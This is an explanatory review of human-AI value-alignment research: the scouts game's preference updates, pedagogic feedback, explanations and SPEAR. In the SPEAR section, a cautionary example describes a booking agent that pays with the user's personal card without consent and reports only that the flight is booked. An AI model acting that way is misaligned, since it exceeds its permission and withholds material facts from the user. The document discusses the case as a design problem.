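### The first-level update

The scouts' first way of learning treats each acceptance or rejection as evidence of the weights. For any plan, the scouts estimate how far it would advance each of the four goals, multiply each result by that goal's weight and add them up to get the plan's value. They then apply the Boltzmann formula from the flight example to the player's decision:

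P(accept) = exp(β × value with the proposal) ÷ [exp(β × value with it) + exp(β × value without it)]

After the player responds, the scouts change the weights in the direction that makes the response more likely:

new weights = old weights + η × β × (results of what the player chose − results the scouts expected)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The "results" are the four goal scores, and the expected results are an average over accepting and rejecting, weighted by how likely each seemed, so a response that the scouts expected changes the weights little. The program also adjusts the new weights if necessary so that they stay positive and add up to 1. Unlike the assistant in the flight example, the scouts keep a single best estimate of the weights rather than a probability for every possible set.

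Suppose a scout proposes a shortcut that raises the time score by 2 and lowers the bomb and exploration scores by 1 each, compared with leaving it out. (These numbers are invented, with β = 1 and η = 0.1.) If all the weights start at 0.25, the gains and losses cancel out, so the scouts expect a 50% chance that the player will accept. If the player accepts, the weight for time rises to 0.35 and the weights for bombs and exploration fall to 0.20. If the player rejects the shortcut, the weight for time falls to 0.15 and the other two rise to 0.30.

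### The second-level update

The first-level update assumes that players judge each proposal on its merits. But players know that the scouts are learning from their feedback, so they may choose it to teach the scouts. Three proposals allow eight combinations of acceptances and rejections, and a player who wants to teach will pick the one that brings the scouts' estimate closest to the true weights.

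The second-level update assumes that players do roughly this:

P(feedback) ∝ exp(−β₂ × squared distance between the weights the scouts would reach and the true weights)

The parameter β₂ sets how reliably the player picks the most instructive feedback. The scouts calculate what they would have learned from each of the eight combinations, then compare what they learned from the feedback they received with the average of all eight. After the first-level update, they take another step in the direction of the difference. They don't know the true weights, so they use the result of the first-level update instead.

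This makes the same acceptance count for more. With β₂ = 10 and only the shortcut to consider, the weights change as follows:

| | Time | Bombs | Exploration | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the player accepts | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After the first-level update | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| After the second-level update | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

Yuan and colleagues compare this to how people understand conversation. A listener learns from the word a speaker chose and from the ones they could have chosen but didn't. For example, someone who says they like warm coffee probably doesn't like it hot, because otherwise they would have said "hot".

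### Pragmatic-pedagogic value alignment

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) uses related reasoning. It starts from an assistance game in which the person acts "pedagogically", choosing actions partly for what they will teach the robot. The robot interprets those actions "pragmatically", as the choices of someone who knows the robot is watching.

In one example, a person wants to make soup, but the robot believes they want salad. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, and only the salad needs spinach. The person waits for a turn instead of adding spinach. A robot that assumes the person is acting as if the robot already knew the recipe learns too little from this and fails to make the soup. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach to make that clear, so the person must want soup.

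Fisac and colleagues calculated how often each approach would succeed with four possible recipes. When the simulated person was fairly reliable (β = 5), the pragmatic robot and pedagogic person cooked the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% for the standard approach. With a very erratic person (β = 1), the figures were 29% and 24%, because mostly random actions give the robot little information about the person's preferences.

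*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022), a later simulation study, also found the largest benefit when information was scarce. With 100 demonstrations per goal, a combined score for inferring and reaching goals rose from 0.15 to 0.62 when one program taught deliberately and another interpreted the demonstrations pragmatically.

No people took part in either simulation, and the method requires the person and the robot to understand each other's reasoning. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person with a blue button and a red one. The blue button would naturally mean "fetch the blue object", but it could just as well mean "fetch the red object" if both sides expected that. If they expect different things, the robot will confidently fetch the wrong object.

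### Whether people really teach

A system that assumes a person is teaching can therefore draw the wrong conclusions if they aren't. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a "literal" person, who just does what is best for the task, with a "pedagogic" one, who acts to teach. In the paper's example, a robot watches someone to find out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show the robot that it's allowed.

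Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is allowed and sees the person use the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, the probability that the grass is allowed falls to one third. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, the probability falls to zero, and the robot becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, which may be false.

Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is never better than the opposite one, which is to take a pedagogic person literally. The proof has three steps:

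1. A robot that takes people literally does at least as well with a pedagogic person as with a literal one, because the pedagogic person is trying to help that robot.
2. With a literal person, the robot that takes people literally does at least as well as one that expects teaching, because its assumption is right.
3. So a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching with a literal person.

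They also tested both robots on recorded data from 60 people who had moved around a grid with safe and dangerous tiles. Half knew that someone else would learn from their path. Even on this half's data, the robot that expected teaching did slightly worse than the literal robot, though the difference wasn't significant. People probably vary in how much they teach, but letting the robot estimate this for each person made no difference.

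The scouts' second-level update comes from *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), which had more encouraging results. People repeatedly chose the most helpful of ten arrows to teach a program which tiles on a small map were good or bad. The program learned significantly more if it assumed that people were teaching it than if it didn't. The assumption didn't help when the teacher chose arrows at random, probably because the program inferred too much from them.

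These results may differ because people had different tasks. In the arrow study, people saw what the program currently believed, and their only task was to teach it. In Milli and Dragan's data, people also earned points for their own path. Players in the Scout Exploration Game were in between, since a rejection both taught the scouts and stopped a path the player didn't want. All the scouts used both updates, so the experiment doesn't show whether the second one helped.

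### Why the scouts propose their best plan

The scouts propose the plan that is best according to their current estimate of the weights. A system designed to learn quickly would normally propose the plan that would be most informative for the player to accept or reject. Yuan and colleagues give two reasons against this. The most informative proposal is usually one that the scouts are very unsure about, so it can make them look unreliable. It also hides their current estimate of the player's priorities.

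For example, if all three proposals ignore suspicious devices and the player cares about bombs, the player can see that the scouts have misunderstood their priorities and reject the proposals. This works only because the proposals reflect what the scouts think the player wants. If the scouts were ignoring the devices just to test the player's reaction, the player would draw the wrong conclusion about what the scouts think.

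A flight assistant faces the same choice. It could propose a flight with a long layover to find out how much the user dislikes layovers, but the user might reasonably conclude that it had ignored their last four direct bookings. If it proposes only flights it thinks the user wants, it may learn nothing when it is confidently wrong about something those proposals don't reveal. Yuan and colleagues didn't compare the two strategies, so their choice rests on argument rather than evidence.

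### How the scouts explain themselves

The experiment had three groups, which differed only in the explanations they saw:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Scout 1 proposes to move along the blue path. |
| Brief explanation | The blue path is in the top 1% of the paths considered for saving time. |
| Full explanation | The brief explanation, plus a statement that Scout 1 wants to save more time at the cost of exploring the map and collecting gold. |

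Brief explanations mention only a proposal's benefits. Full explanations also give its costs and describe how the scouts' estimate of the weights is changing.

To write an explanation, the program picks a sentence template and fills it with information from the scouts' planning, including their current weights. Templates differ in, for example, whether they mention an alternative or name a target. After each round, the player rates how satisfied they are with the latest proposals and explanations. The program uses these ratings to track which kinds of template the player finds useful, allowing for changes during the game.

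Some templates have a shorter version for messages the player has already seen. Yuan and colleagues took this idea from research on chimpanzees, among whom raising an arm to start a play fight gradually becomes a signal meaning "let's play". Similarly, a player who has read the full sentence several times needs only an abbreviation.

Choosing explanations by satisfaction is less risky here than in the example of the assistant that searched three airlines, because the ratings affect how the scouts phrase an explanation, while the planner supplies the facts. A template could still leave out something the player needed to know.

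The study is one of eight that Bauer and colleagues reviewed, and they found no test of fidelity in any of them. That seems a little harsh here, because Yuan and colleagues regularly asked players to estimate the scouts' weights and compared the answers with the weights the scouts were actually using. If the explanations had misdescribed those weights, players who relied on them should have given poor estimates. This is closer to a test of fidelity than a satisfaction survey is, though it doesn't check every sentence of the explanations.

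### Results

Yuan and colleagues analysed the games of 135 students, 45 in each group. They measured how well the scouts had learned by ranking the four goals by their true weights and by the scouts' estimates, then comparing the rankings with Kendall's correlation coefficient. It is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. If no goals are tied, it also gives the share of pairs that the scouts put in the right order, as the second row of this table shows:

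| | No explanation | Brief | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the scouts' weights and the true ones | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Equivalent share of pairs in the right order | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| Rounds of feedback | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Minutes of play | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |

The scouts learned in every group, but learned significantly more from players who saw explanations. The difference appeared within the first quarter of the game and lasted until the end. All the scouts learned in the same way and received a similar number of responses, so players who saw explanations must have given more useful feedback. This is the study's most important result because it shows that explaining a system's choices can help the system learn what people want.

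It also fits earlier research, described by Gombolay in *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability*, in which people could get worse at teaching a robot when its attempts were their only feedback.

Brief and full explanations did not differ significantly on this measure. One possible reason is that players could respond in only eight ways, so knowing more about a proposal rarely changed the best response. Another is that players already had a map and three scouts to think about and couldn't use the extra detail. If the limited responses were the reason, an assistant's full explanations might help more when users can reply in their own words, but not if players had too much to think about.

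Full explanations did help players understand the scouts. In the second half of the game, players who saw full explanations estimated the scouts' weights more accurately than players who saw brief explanations or none. The advantage was clear over no explanations (p < 0.001) but less certain over brief ones (p between 0.02 and 0.03 at each of three points). Players without explanations didn't become more accurate during the game, although they watched the scouts for about 20 minutes.

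This result is less surprising because the full explanations described the scouts' changing weights and the test asked about those weights. It still shows that players read the explanations and remembered enough to answer, but games with full explanations took about ten minutes longer than those with brief ones.

Explanations didn't affect how much players said they trusted the scouts. Yuan and colleagues point out that the scouts always reached their destination and were unlikely to do anything disastrous, so players in every group had reason to trust them. Explanations might affect trust in a game where the scouts could fail badly.

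### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment didn't test whether tailoring the explanations helped. The program chose templates to suit each player in both groups that saw explanations, so there was no comparison with fixed explanations. The benefit could therefore have come entirely from giving players any explanation at all. In CX-ToM, tailoring accounted for very little of the gain.

The second-level update may also have widened the gap between the groups. It assumes that players know the scouts' current estimate and choose feedback to correct it, but players without explanations had a poor idea of what the scouts believed. The scouts may have mistaken these players' feedback for deliberate corrections, which is the more dangerous of Milli and Dragan's two mistakes. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since players with brief explanations understood the scouts less well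 than those with full ones but taught them about equally well. Repeating the game with only the first-level update would show whether the second-level update widened the gap.

The researchers' exclusions also add some uncertainty. After removing 19 students who failed attention checks, they removed another 13 whose results were unusually high or low. Seven of these had seen full explanations, four had seen none and two had seen brief ones. Excluding people based on the outcome being studied can make differences between groups look clearer than they are, but the difference between no explanation and full explanations is so large that it is unlikely to depend on this alone.

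The researchers assigned each player one of seven sets of weights and kept the percentages on the screen throughout the game, so players didn't have to work out what they wanted. Real users have no such display. The novelist who asked for blunt criticism and then disliked it, for example, couldn't have said what percentage of their satisfaction depended on honesty, and an explanation might have changed how much they valued it. Players' preferences in the game were fixed, so explanations could only help the scouts learn them.

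Finally, the experiment measured whether the scouts knew the weights. Yuan and colleagues left the effect on task performance for later work. Better knowledge of the weights may not improve performance, because a scout that wrongly ranks two minor goals may still choose the best path. A mistake about the most important goal would matter much more, but Kendall's coefficient counts both mistakes equally.

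### Robots that correct a person's beliefs

The scouts learned what players wanted but didn't account for players being wrong about the map. In *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025) built a robot that fetches several items for a person and uses Bayesian inference to estimate both the order in which the person wants them and where the person thinks each one is. In a study with 110 participants, a robot that took these wants and beliefs into account was more transparent to people and reduced misunderstandings.

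Several of the same researchers then tested whether people accept a robot's corrections. In *Can You Handle The Truth?* (Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025), each of 98 participants watched an experimenter put a red, a green and a blue ball into three boxes. While the participant was out of the room filling in a questionnaire, the experimenter swapped two of the balls, as Anne moves the marble in the false-belief test. The participant then had to ask a robot for the balls in a certain order. The robot told half the participants that a ball had moved, and went along with the mistake for the rest.

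The robot's corrections were right, but 42 of the 50 people who received one rejected it. The two groups didn't differ in how much they trusted the robot or how warm and competent they thought it was. Participants had watched the balls go into the boxes, which may be why they believed their memory over the robot.

The assistant that tells a user the cheapest fare no longer includes a suitcase could have the same problem. It may correctly infer the user's false belief, explain the change and still not be believed. A user who can open the airline's luggage rules is better able to check the explanation than someone looking at three closed boxes, so providing a way to check might help, though Hellou and colleagues didn't test this.

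The robot can also help the person become a better teacher. Gombolay describes Reciprocal MIND MELD, a system that estimates how a person's demonstrations tend to go wrong, such as correcting the robot too late or too strongly, and tells them how to improve. This feedback made the robot's behaviour more closely match what people expected. It explains the person's teaching rather than the robot's decisions, but the person and the robot still each learn from the other.

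### Language models and feedback in words

Language models let people give richer feedback than an acceptance or a rejection. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot that plans with a language model. The robot learns from direct instructions and from the adjustments people make in daily life, sometimes without intending to teach it. For example, someone might move a cup that the robot has put away. Li and colleagues keep this feedback as text instead of converting it into a numerical reward, and the language model uses it in later plans along with feedback about what is physically possible. The paper is mainly about the robot learning from people, while the scouts also reported back what they had learned.

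Choices can, however, convey preferences as well as words do. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared AI predictions based on people's written descriptions of their preferences with predictions based on their choices. As few as two choices were as useful as a written description, mainly because people had difficulty putting their preferences into words. When people could decide which method to use, they often picked the less accurate one. The scouts' accept and reject buttons may therefore have been less of a handicap than they seem.

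Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, combined the two. Their system learns from choices, then states what it has inferred in words so that the person can correct it. This is probably the closest that a system based on language models has come to the scouts experiment. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads pairs of options, such as films, and writes reasons why someone might prefer each one.
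2. It condenses these reasons into a short list of named features. For films, the ten features include emotional depth, humour and action.
3. The system links each name to a direction in the numerical representation of the options, so that it can translate between weights and words.
4. A person chooses between two options. The system shows three statements about what the choice suggests, for example that the person likes emotional depth.
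5. The person edits the statements, and the system uses both the choices and the edits to estimate their preferences.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Each person made 20 choices. Some could only keep or remove each statement, while others could change it on a five-point scale from "skip" to "love". The table shows how much the edits improved predictions of people's other choices, compared with using the choices alone:

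| | Keep or remove | Five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | +4.5 points | +2.3 points |
| Films | −0.7 points (not significant) | +2.6 points |

The edits helped most when the system had seen only a few choices, and helped less as it saw more. An assistant would probably gain more from showing its assumptions to a new user than to one with years of bookings it can learn from.

In every condition, people preferred the description of their tastes that took their edits into account. Even people who could only keep or remove statements about films preferred it, although their edits did not make the predictions more accurate. They may have preferred it only because they recognised their own corrections.

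The scouts experiment shows that explanations can improve ordinary feedback, but players couldn't correct the scouts' weights directly. In the experiment by Wojtowicz and colleagues, people could correct the system's inferences, but no group saw the inferences without being able to edit them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reading an inference from the effect of changing it. It also didn't test whether people learned to predict the system. The system only predicted choices between listed options, whereas an assistant also converses and acts.

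### SPEAR and assistants that act over time

Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, argue that assistants need this kind of two-way communication for as long as people use them. The letters of SPEAR stand for five questions that a designer should answer:

- **Specification:** How do the user and the assistant agree on what the user wants?
- **Process:** When should the assistant act, ask, leave a decision to the user or pause?
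- **Evaluation:** How can the user tell whether it succeeded?
- **Adaptation:** What should it remember from past tasks, and what should it forget?
- **Recalibration:** How do users adjust their trust and expectations as they learn what it can do?

The first four are mostly about adapting the assistant to the user. The last is about the user's model of the assistant, which Yuan and colleagues measured by asking players to estimate the scouts' weights.

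Long and Chilton's examples also show problems that couldn't arise in a half-hour game. In one, a user asks an agent to book a flight for a conference. The company's payment account has expired, so the agent pays with the user's personal card and reports only that the flight is booked. It inferred the right flight, but the user never agreed to the payment. The scouts never faced a similar decision, because accepting a path gave them permission for everything on it.

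In another example, a user says a less convenient airport is fine if it saves at least $100. If the agent stores this as a general preference and the user keeps accepting its proposals, each acceptance seems to confirm a rule the user meant only for one trip. The first-level update would lead to the same mistake, because it treats every acceptance as evidence of what the user wants. Long and Chilton suggest the agent occasionally ask whether to keep the rule.

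SPEAR is a position paper with no experiment. No published test of a conversational assistant seems to measure both how well the assistant learns a user's preferences and how well the user comes to understand the assistant. Such a test could borrow most of its design from the Scout Exploration Game, but it would need a group that sees the same explanations as everyone else, and users who bring their own preferences.
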